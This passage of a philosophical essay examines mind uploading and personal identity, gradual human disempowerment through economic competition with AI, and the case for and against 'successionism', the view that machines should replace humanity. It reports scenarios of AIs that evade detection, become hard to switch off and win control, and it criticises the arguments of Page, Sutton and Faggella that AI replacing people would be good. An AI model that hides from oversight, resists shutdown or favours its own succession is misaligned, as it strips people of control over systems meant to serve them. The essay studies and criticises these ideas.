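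Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks isolation would cut people off from progress, and that inferiority might not work between minds of such different speeds and would make people's lives much less significant if it did. He seems to dismiss these options too quickly. Plenty of people already live happily without being important, and someone who would rather tend an orchard than redesign her brain may find isolation attractive and might not miss having a say over the wider world.

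In Hanson's economy, different people would get different outcomes from this list. The few dozen uploads whom everyone wants to copy would be integrated, and the rest would be inferior, or extinct if their savings ran out.

Chalmers expects that people who integrate with the machines and want to match their speed will eventually have to give up their biological brains entirely. If the resulting emulations aren't conscious, or are different people, integration would amount to extinction for those who choose it.

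### Whether an emulation would feel anything

Some philosophers, such as John Searle and Ned Block, are sympathetic to the view that consciousness requires biology. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

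In his main argument, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon part that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the rest one by one. If the final system feels nothing, your experience must have vanished along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If your consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have made the difference between a full inner life and none. Chalmers finds that extremely unlikely. The problem with gradual fading is that halfway through, you might see only in black and white while sincerely telling everyone how red the sunset was. Your reasoning would work perfectly, yet you would be completely wrong about your own experience. Chalmers concludes that your consciousness most probably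 stays throughout.

Searle has argued that replacing a brain with silicon part by part would gradually remove conscious experience. This is less absurd than it first sounds, since some people who go blind after a brain injury insist that they can still see. But other people can detect their mistake, for example when they walk into furniture, whereas a person with a half-silicon brain would make no mistakes that anyone could find.

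A sceptic might also object that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on how a system is organised, and he thinks the replacement argument shows that consciousness is one of them.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that reasoning alone can settle whether an emulated mind would be conscious, since silicon may turn out to be unable to support experience. She has proposed replacing a part of someone's brain that is involved in consciousness with a chip and asking whether they have lost any experience. If they report a loss, we learn that this chip doesn't work, but we learn less if they report no loss, because a chip that copied the neurons' signals perfectly would produce the same report whether or not the experience was still there.

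Chalmers expects people to stop worrying once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but normal behaviour can't settle the question, just as it couldn't for the merged man after his stroke.

Chalmers's argument also covers only perfect replacements. The employers in Hanson's scenario would want a model good enough to write contracts, and would presumably choose the cheapest. If some chemical process affected how a lawyer feels but not how well she works, competition would favour leaving it out. We could then get an economy full of emulations that work well and say they are happy, but we could not use Chalmers's argument to conclude that any of them are conscious.

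### Two ways of copying Dave

A conscious emulation might still be somebody else. If you had an identical twin whose brain matched yours molecule for molecule, your twin would have the same kind of experiences as you, but you would still object if someone wanted to kill you and said it was fine because your twin would live. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) promises that a successful upload "should feel like you", but your twin could meet that standard without being you.

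Chalmers tests survival with two cases about a man named Dave. In one, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon every month for 100 months. He stays conscious throughout and never notices a change. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and if none does, he is still alive at the end.

In Moravec's version of this operation, the patient is conscious while software takes over from the brain, and the software can then move to another machine. Moravec thought the patient would survive because, like Kurzweil, he believed a person is a pattern rather than the material that carries it.

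In the other case, a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an emulation of him. Chalmers calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally thinks he is the original and has the right to Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

Philosophers who think survival requires biological continuity, in which the same living brain or body carries on, can easily explain the scan, because Dave still has his living brain. The slow replacement is harder for them. No living brain remains after 100 months, so they have to say that Dave died, but they can't say when. Chalmers, like Kurzweil, points out that ordinary brains replace their matter too. The biological theorist can reply that a living brain replaces its own molecules as part of staying alive, whereas a silicon part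 is not alive.

Those who think survival requires only psychological continuity, such as memories and character that carry on in the right way, have the opposite difficulty. They can say that Dave survives the slow replacement, but after the scan two people have his memories. These two can't be the same man, because they now see different things. Some philosophers answer that Dave survives as whichever continuer is closest to him, which makes his survival depend on whether somebody else exists. Chalmers prefers to say that Dave has split and survives as both.

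Suppose Dave had instead paid a clinic for an upload that destroys the brain, and the machine made the copy but left his brain intact. An hour later, a technician apologises and offers to destroy it now. Dave would probably run, although the only thing that has changed since he signed the form is that he has lived another hour. Someone who believes in splitting can say that he now stands to lose that hour, as Hanson's uploads lose the memory of a party, and that his fear is out of proportion to the loss. Someone who believes in biological continuity will say that he is right to be afraid and was wrong to sign the form.

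Professional philosophers are split as well. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers cited by Chalmers, 34% leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, which 38% considered survival and 31% considered death. It didn't ask about uploading.

Chalmers is fairly confident that a person would survive a gradual upload, but he would hesitate before an instant one that destroyed the brain. He also considers the possibility that there is no deep fact about survival, even from one day to the next. In that case, we would have only various kinds of connection to our future selves, and uploading would not be much worse than waking up in the morning, because ordinary survival would also amount to less than we assume.

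The method he trusts most, gradual replacement, is likely to come late. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect it to be the first form of scanning, because a device would have to work inside a living brain and exchange signals with it at a microscopic scale. They are also pessimistic about scanning a brain without harming it. In living tissue, the movement of water limits magnetic resonance imaging to details of about 7.7 micrometres, around 1,500 times too coarse. The first people to be copied would probably have to have their brains cut into slices for scanning.

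People who die before then have a fainter hope, that a superintelligence might rebuild them from videos, writings and the memories of friends. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that even a recording of everything a person saw and did would be enough, since it would hold less than two bits per synapse in the brain. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might get further than this suggests, because it would already know how human brains work in general. He plans to write about the singularity in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

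The disagreement may end without being resolved. After a few generations, almost everyone might be certain that people survive uploading, even if it had killed everyone who tried it. The people who upload will be those who already believe they will survive. Their emulations will remember going into the clinic and coming out feeling well, and they will tell others that it works. The doubters will keep their biological brains and, if Hanson is right, become a steadily smaller part of the population.

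## Replacement through competition

The biological lawyers in Hanson's economy lost their work to cheaper copies although nobody wished them harm. Several writers think humanity as a whole could be displaced in the same way, without machines attacking us or anyone deciding to replace us. In their argument, people who hand a little more over to machines do better than people who don't, and the handover continues until nobody can undo it.

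### Joy's warning

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and heard him tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes the passage that troubled him most. In its scenario, machines can do everything better than people, who let them make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make. By then people can't turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

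Joy turned the page and found that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw "some merit" in the quoted passage's reasoning.

Moravec's *Robot* compares a free market in superior robots to the joining of North and South America by a land bridge. In Moravec's account, northern mammals then eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what humans could pay, even though the robots hated no one. The losing side doesn't always vanish, however. One marsupial, the opossum, moved north and now lives as far away as Canada.

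When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but getting used to the machines is how Kaczynski's drift works, because people who are used to a machine's decisions get out of practice at making their own.

Joy also rejected the idea that robots would be our children, and doubted that anyone who moved into a machine would still be the same person or even human, but he gave little argument for either view. His better objection was that people who had so much trouble with simple things were in no position to design a replacement for themselves. He based this on his own career, which he had spent trying to make software reliable, without complete success.

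### What competition would do to the winners

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined uploads who pay outside programs to do parts of their thinking. Sotala (2012) also takes up this scenario in *Technology will destroy human nature*. An upload might rent a program for arithmetic, then one for putting her thoughts into words, and finally one for running her life. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves would be less efficient, and rivals who rent programs would gradually displace them. If none of the rented programs is conscious, the result could be a thriving economy without any conscious beings.

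In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners stay conscious but have no fun. People enjoy music, jokes and sport because enjoying them once helped their ancestors have children, but that advantage may not last. Bostrom considered whether some of these activities might survive as displays to impress others, as the peacock's tail has. But an employer who could test a mind directly would not need such displays.

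Sotala compares the danger to Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. Shorter strands copied faster, and the material soon lost more than four-fifths of its length because it no longer needed the genes for infecting a cell. Sotala fears that AIs unburdened by respect for human life and property might similarly outcompete AIs that respect both.

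Consciousness may not be as easy to lose as those genes. Chalmers thinks any system organised to reason as we do is conscious. If he is right, selection can't remove consciousness without changing how the system reasons. But Bostrom's uploads do change how they reason, by renting one program after another, and nobody knows whether experience would survive that. Enjoyment looks easier to lose, because many people already do excellent work that they dislike.

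These minds would be our descendants by continuity of mind, at least at first, and they might never lose control to anyone else. In Bostrom's scenarios, replacement means that the most successful of us lose what we value.

### Natural selection among programs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the argument to the kind of AI that companies already build. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI systems meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules, engineers base each version on the one before, and customers adopt some systems more than others. Selection could also work quickly, because it acts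 over generations, and a generation of software can be very short.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, a company might use one AI that is easy to turn off and another that is so embedded in its daily work that turning it off would be inconvenient. The company will eventually turn off the first and keep the second, even though the second never tried to survive.

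*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) stretches the word "selfish" further, applying it to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By that standard, any popular product with complicated inner workings is selfish. The argument would work just as well without the word, which makes the process sound needlessly sinister.

Hendrycks gives the example of some companies telling their AI never to break the law while others tell it only not to get caught. He expects systems that follow the looser rule to do better because it leaves them more options. Suppose that 1% of systems follow the looser rule and that they spread 5% faster than the rest in each generation. They would become the majority after about 95 generations, or about eight years if a generation lasts a month.

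Now suppose that developers also find a tenth of the looser systems in each generation and retrain them to follow the strict rule. A hundred looser systems grow to 105, but the developers convert ten or eleven of those, which leaves fewer than they started with. The Price equation separates the two effects:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is 1 for a system with the looser rule and 0 for one with the strict rule, and w is the number of successors a system leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δ marks a change from one generation to the next. The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures the effect of retraining on the successors. In this example, the retraining term is about twice as large as the selection term and has the opposite sign, so the looser rule dies out.

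Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't settle which traits will spread. Dogs met them too, and became friendlier than wolves because people preferred friendly ones. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, also doesn't fit his conclusion well. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove and necessary for some websites. By his reasoning, these selfish traits should have helped it survive, but it died out because people found it slow and insecure and other browsers were better.

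But people can judge a browser by using it, whereas Hendrycks worries about AIs that only appear useful to owners who know less than the AIs do. Penalising only the systems that get caught favours those best at hiding. If developers find fewer than about one in twenty of the looser systems in each generation, those systems start to spread again. Human preferences also stop mattering much once AIs choose which other AIs to use.

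### Four supermarkets

In Hendrycks's story, competition pushes companies to give their AIs broader and broader tasks. He does not say exactly when it becomes too late to turn back, so here is a version with numbers.

Suppose four supermarket chains feed a country, and each makes three pence of profit on every pound of sales. At each chain, several hundred buyers decide what to order. One chain installs an AI that proposes orders, and its buyers overrule about one in twenty. After a year, the accounts show that most of those corrections lost money, so the chain lets the AI place orders itself and keeps the buyers to monitor it. Less food goes to waste, which saves two pence per pound of sales. The buyers could still take over ordering again at short notice.

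The chain uses the saving to cut its prices. Its rivals have to match the cut, and until they install similar systems they make one penny in the pound instead of three. Soon all four are making three pence again, and shoppers have received the whole saving. A chain that went back to human ordering would make only one penny, so its shareholders would complain, but it would survive.

A few years later the chains dismiss their buyers and tell the AIs to run the supply as profitably as they can. The AIs now bargain with the suppliers' AIs and sign contracts within seconds. This saves another two pence, which competition again forces the chains to pass on to shoppers. A chain that returned to human buyers would now lose a penny on every pound it sold. Its directors could still order the return, but that would bankrupt the company, so no chain can go back alone.

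The country as a whole still has that power. Parliament could make all four chains rehire their buyers, and none would lose customers to the others. Food would cost about 4% more, and many of the old buyers would be glad to return.

Fifteen years later, the buyers have retired and nobody has trained new ones. The suppliers no longer employ people who know how to sell to human buyers. If Parliament switched the AIs off, the shops would run out of food in three days. Going back to human buyers would take years, and the AIs would have to help train them.

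People could no longer reverse the change quickly once the last human buyers who could do the job had left. The AIs made no important new decision that week, and the only visible sign of the loss was probably the buyers' retirement.

Parliament could have prevented this quite cheaply by requiring chains to have human buyers supply one shop in twenty throughout. The extra four pence in the pound at those shops would have averaged out at a fifth of a penny in the pound across all shops. No chain would have paid even that unless its rivals had to pay it too. So the drift is avoidable as long as someone outside the competition notices it in time and wants to stop it.

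### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a reason to doubt that lawmakers will keep wanting to prevent human replacement. They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together. They argue that these systems have served human interests fairly well largely because they couldn't run without people. Companies need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. As machines replace people in each role, the institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

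The losses can also reinforce one another. In the supermarket country, the government used to raise much of its money by taxing wages, but it now depends on taxing companies that employ almost nobody. Those companies can pay for campaigns against a law on human buyers, and AI systems write most of the articles voters read about it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says this danger could remain even if engineers prevent AIs from scheming against us. A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, presents the paper as further support for a 2019 essay in which Paul Christiano described misaligned AI causing humanity to go out "with a whimper".

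The argument depends on the historical claim that institutions treat people well because they need them. This is surely partly true, but states also support the very old and the severely disabled. Self-interest may explain some of that support, since everyone expects to be old, but much of it comes from affection and a sense of duty. 80,000 Hours' summary of the paper also lists voting and consumer demand as checks on institutions. People who don't work can still vote, and they can still buy things if they have money.

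Norway is a useful comparison because its government receives a great deal of money from oil, which takes few workers to produce, yet it has remained democratic and generous. Norway was already a democracy before it found the oil, so it may matter a lot whether democracy comes before the wealth. However, Norwegians still run the government and do most of the country's other work, and no country has yet stopped needing its people altogether.

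If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans could permanently lose control without dying out. Shops might stay full and pensions might arrive every month, but people would no longer have any way to insist that this continue.

### Owning the machines

People could protect themselves by owning shares, as Hanson advised for his economy of copies. A child who inherits a factory can't run it, but she still receives the profits because the law protects her.

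Even if humans keep ownership of capital, people who own none of it may fare badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes over paid jobs and people who relied on them can no longer afford basic necessities. Joy's quotation from Kaczynski also covers a case in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines. That elite might exterminate everyone else, encourage them to have fewer children until they died out, or keep them as contented as domestic animals.

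Ownership can also shift without theft. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth, and trusts run by AIs for no human beneficiary own 1%. All wealth earns 5% a year. The trusts reinvest everything, while people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 2% a year. After about 160 years the trusts own half of the wealth, although people are more than twenty times richer than at the start.

Most of us would accept that bargain if we could live on the money, which depends on prices. Moravec's comparison with marsupials would be fair after all if land prices rose more than our wealth. For example, if the trusts bid up the price of land fiftyfold to build power stations, people with twenty times the money could afford less than half as much land as before, including the land that grows their food.

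A country could ban such trusts or tax them heavily. The ownership reply therefore depends on the law continuing to protect people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would once the state no longer needed them. I think the reply still has some force, because AIs that own property or trade with one another might want secure property rights too, as Hanson expects of his copies. But laws can protect property in general while denying that protection to a particular group, as human laws have done many times.

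### AIs that take our side

People could also have their own AIs. A trade union might run one that reads every contract the supermarkets sign, and Parliament might have one that warns it when the last trained buyers are about to retire. These AIs could keep up with other AIs, which human inspectors could not.

Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. This is plausible when the two compete for the same customers, because an AI that devotes a tenth of its effort to protecting people has only nine-tenths left for winning business. But taxpayers fund the police, who therefore don't need to compete with burglars for customers and succeed by making burglary unprofitable. AIs that defended people could work in the same way if they had secure funding and the power to shut other systems down.

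Hendrycks recommends institutions that encourage cooperation, limits on what AIs may do, and careful design of their motives. But people would need to know that their defenders were really defending them. In the supermarket country, a human would need to know something about buying food to check the AI's warning, so the country would still have to keep some human buyers.

### Slowing down together

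Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and even to give up seeking some kinds of knowledge. Vinge had thought competition would defeat any such agreement. Joy answered that the United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally. It had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

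The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that robots and genetic engineering would be harder to restrict. Companies expected to make a great deal of money from them, whereas almost nobody makes money from anthrax. Inspectors would have to look inside private businesses, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

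He also observed that checking gets harder when forbidden work looks like permitted work. Permitted and forbidden delegation to AI can look almost identical. An inspector who visits a supermarket's head office may find the same program whether it advises the buyers or replaces them. If a buyer clicks "approve" four hundred times an hour, the records will still show that a human approved every order.

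Yet an agreement on delegation could tolerate some cheating. A supermarket that secretly dismissed its buyers would only take customers from its rivals until somebody caught it, whereas a secret laboratory might release a plague that kills millions, the kind of disaster Joy feared most. Much like tax law, the agreement would only need to hold for most companies most of the time.

Countries are harder to hold to an agreement than companies, because no legislature has authority over them. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could steer evolution away from the outcomes he feared. He used the term for a world order with a single decision-maker, which could be a democratic world government or a dictator. A singleton could tax beings that had lost the capacity for joy and subsidise those that still enjoyed things like music. But it would have no rivals whose example could reveal its mistakes.

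### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the main fault of this argument is that the people in it barely react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. Real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the AI arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

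He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. That describes a single decision-maker better than it describes the four supermarkets, because a chain that rejects a technology its competitors adopt will go bankrupt, even if rejecting it was the right choice. Parliament can ban the technology for all four, so Jedlička's point is strongest where people can act together.

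Beliefs about the future can also encourage or discourage replacement. Jedlička recalls the sociologists' example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If every supermarket believes its rivals are about to replace their buyers, each has a reason to do it first, but if they all believe Parliament will soon forbid it, they may not bother to start.

Earlier forecasts give some support to his doubts. Brown and Duguid, in a reply to Joy, recalled that futurists in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, and nuclear power grew less than its supporters hoped, partly because of public opposition. But people feared nuclear power and could see the plants. A shopper whose groceries have become 4% cheaper has little reason to protest, and by the time she has one, the buyers may have retired.

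### Modified humans under the same pressure

People who modified themselves could be on either side of this competition. Joy worried that genetic engineering might split humanity into separate and unequal species, which would threaten the idea of equality that democracy rests on. But modified people would still need food, courts and hospitals. Institutions that depended on these people might therefore keep serving human needs, and unmodified people would share some of the benefit.

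Modified people would also compete with one another. Suppose a safe treatment lets lawyers get by on four hours of sleep a night. The first to take it get ahead, and soon nobody becomes a partner without it. The lawyers still gain extra waking hours, so perhaps no one minds. Then comes a treatment that stops them from finding contracts boring, followed by one that stops them from missing their children while they are at work. Each lawyer chooses each treatment freely, but those who refuse earn less.

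This would happen more slowly than with software, because genetic changes take a generation to reach the workplace, which gives people time to see the results and object. Drugs and implants could spread much faster, though. The lawyers might still lose to a cheaper machine, because no treatment would remove the cost of keeping a human body alive. One lawyer might have taken the first treatment to earn more for her family, and by the third she would no longer miss them.

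## Whether machine succession should be welcomed

Some technologists, called successionists, want machines to replace people or say they wouldn't mind. They think we should welcome machine successors even if humanity ends.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of speciesism for preferring humans to future digital life. The accusation implies that loyalty to one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. The disagreement apparently ended their friendship, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

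Page's reasons reached the public mostly through *Life 3.0*, a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the main claim, that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them.

The charge of speciesism has some force. If a machine can suffer, the fact that it runs on silicon is a poor reason to ignore its suffering. That is a reason to treat digital minds well, but it doesn't require letting them take over, just as a host can regard her guests as equals without giving them the house.

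In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that took up Page's view and wants to develop AI as fast as possible. A website promoting e/acc declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", as Alexander notes, while an issue of the movement's newsletter called human flourishing a core value. Both statements could be sincere, since people can be fond of humanity without thinking the future needs it. Verdon agreed in 2022 that the consciousness he wanted to preserve did not have to be human, according to Truthdig.

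Verdon also appeals to physics, claiming that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that e/acc should speed this process up. Even if the physics is right, it gives us no reason to help, just as the fact that water runs downhill gives people in low-lying countries no reason to stop building dykes.

### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, the movement's most distinguished ally, helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. He has won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In a 2023 talk, he argued that succession to AI was inevitable and that we should not resist it. Truthdig also attributes to him the warning that machines may "displace us from existence", but those words come from Moravec's 2000 article, which Sutton was presumably quoting.

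Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

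The second and third steps of Sutton's argument look plausible if research continues. The first is supposed to show that nobody can stop the research, but countries can agree on one prohibition without sharing a view of how to run the world. Governments that disagreed about much else phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder to ban because those chemicals had cheap substitutes, but the first step doesn't show that a ban is impossible.

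The last step holds between humans and chimpanzees but much less among humans, where ministers regularly overrule cleverer scientists. How far it applies to machines depends on how large the gap in intelligence becomes and on whether the machines want power. The conclusion also leaves open who the successors are. They could include people who merge with machines, as Kurzweil envisages, so someone could accept all four steps and still want to become one of them.

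The four steps don't include the claim that succession would be good. Everyone dies, but that is no reason to welcome death, or to die this year rather than in thirty years. Sutton needs a further argument to get from "this will happen" to "we should accept it", and he offers two.

In the same interview, Sutton said it was partly our choice whether to regard the machines as our offspring and take pride in them. He made the point more sharply to David A. Price, who wrote about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn their child off for doing the wrong thing.

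Parents can let go of a child without putting everybody else at risk because she grows up among police, courts and other adults about as strong as she is. All of those protections might fail against a superhuman machine, which is why people want an off button for it, even though parents wouldn't want one for their child.

Sutton also argues from the good of the universe. He told Price that humanity is not sacred and is the most interesting part of the universe only for now. He thought it "would be OK" for humanity to go if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

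The philosopher Derek Shiller, quoted in Truthdig, assumes that we will be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose. He argues that we should then engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to beings with better lives than ours.

Suppose an island can support either a thousand people, whose lives we score at 10 each, or a thousand artificial minds with lives worth 20. Replacing the people doubles the total from 10,000 to 20,000, and nobody has to be killed if the islanders stop having children. But by the same reasoning, the artificial minds should be replaced as soon as someone can design minds with lives worth 30. No one on the island could ever count on staying there, however good their lives were, because each would matter only for the well-being they added to the total. Most people reject this reasoning in smaller cases, such as a hospital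 letting a gloomy patient die so that a cheerful one can have the bed, even if that raises average well-being.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks a machine should replace us only if it is a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future. It would have to be conscious, with a richer inner life than ours. It would also have to keep extending its own powers and discovering new kinds of value, an ability he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making".

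In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella praised his courage in saying so there. Faggella described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe. He said humanity carries the torch now, but AI might carry it much further.

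Comparing machine succession to passing a torch undermines the case for replacing humanity, because a flame can light a second torch without going out. If conscious machines would be wonderful, that is a reason to create them, perhaps on some of the many uninhabited planets. It is a reason to replace humanity only if there isn't room for both.

His criteria are also hard to apply. The machine that computes digits of pi would be very good at extending its own powers and would fail only on consciousness, which we have no test for. We might therefore be unable to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one until it was too late to choose between them.

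Landymore objects that successionists treat humans as expendable yet assume humanity has an important part in the cosmic plan, as the stepping stone to something better. If humans have no cosmic importance, it is hard to see why their successors would have any. Faggella can answer that he himself cares about what comes after humans, but then he is stating a preference, like the people he accuses of caring too much about their own species.

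### Musk and the bootloader

Musk had worried about AI before his argument with Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, by Ginevra Davis, describes his 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. Musk said a colony on Mars would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there, and Musk had no reply.

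In August 2014, Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By April 2025, he thought it increasingly appeared that they were. In a post that the press reported in early October 2026, he wrote that it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence travelled beyond Earth.

Commentators disagreed about what Musk meant. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) treats the post as a new version of his old warning and says he remains concerned about safety. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), thinks he has made peace with succession, and recalls that he first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's views. Parekh, in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*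 (2026), calls him resigned.

Musk's other statements don't settle the question. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a February 2026 podcast interview that Musk would be satisfied if the AIs were conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survived. In July, Musk told The Economist that humans were no more likely to stay in charge of superhuman AI than chimpanzees were to be in charge of us. He put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%. But he also said that his feelings moved between exhilaration and terror "even intraday", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. Given those shifts, a single post is weak evidence of a settled philosophy.

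Musk's post also fits several views. A bootloader succeeds when the main system starts, so he may have been describing only what success would mean for a species with that job. He did not say that he was happy for humans to have that job, or that they would be gone by the time the machines reached the stars.

Davis is more sympathetic to the job of bootloader. She writes that people often act as bootloaders for one another, and gives the example of the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to make the journey, and they could live with their children in the new country. With machine succession, some people might make an irreversible choice for the rest of humanity.

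### How many people agree

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people hold successionist beliefs but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". This is an insider's impression, unsupported by any count of AI researchers.

Polls about extinction don't measure public support for succession. Truthdig cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Someone might say they aren't worried because they look forward to machines replacing us, or because they would hate it but think it will never happen. To distinguish these views, a pollster would have to ask whether it would be acceptable for better machines to take our place, and specify whether anyone would die in the process.

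### Preferring one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery accepts part of Page's charge against Musk, agreeing that a theory of value on which only biological humans count would be hard to defend. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not let anyone replace her relatives with smarter, kinder and happier strangers, and she doesn't think she needs a theory to justify that.

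This defence is better than it may seem. Parents who save their own child from a fire before a more talented child are not mistaken about the value of talent. Panickssery can also accept a very gradual improvement of humanity, in which each generation gives birth to the next and approves of it, because no one is replaced at any point.

Successionists can reply that people have used loyalty to their own kind to defend terrible things, and ask why that loyalty should stop at the species. Some people feel no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to conscious machines of the same era, and Panickssery's argument gives them no reason to feel otherwise.

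The first reply is mistaken because preferring a group is different from harming outsiders. You may lock your door to protect your family, even though partiality to them wouldn't entitle you to rob the neighbours. Alexander makes a similar point by imagining a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He also asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out her people would have been racist.

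The second reply is harder to answer. Partiality gives people a reason to defend humanity only if they feel it, and it gives machines no reason to spare us. If humans may favour their own kind without further justification, their successors may do the same. Panickssery's argument is therefore strongest as a reason not to build anything that could overpower us.

### What a successor would have to be like

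Alexander doesn't insist that the future must be human. He tells two stories about AIs that take over the galaxy. In one, they live peacefully alongside people for a while, and some merge with them. The AIs then leave for the stars, where they argue about politics and make art that we couldn't understand, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, and it destroys every record of us to use the atoms.

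He draws his conditions from the differences between the stories. He would want a successor to be conscious, and would be more willing to accept a society of distinct individuals than a single hive mind. He would also want art, philosophy and curiosity to survive, but warns that they might not. Even a paperclip maximiser needs physics, but music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains developed, and training an AI ruthlessly for one goal might remove anything like it. He would be most willing to accept successors that did not replace us by force.

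A successionist might object that these conditions describe ourselves, just as a fish would probably require its successors to have gills. They might add that a hive mind with no music might have something better that we can't imagine. But accepting this would mean giving up things we know to be good for something nobody can describe, and someone could make the same case for the paperclips.

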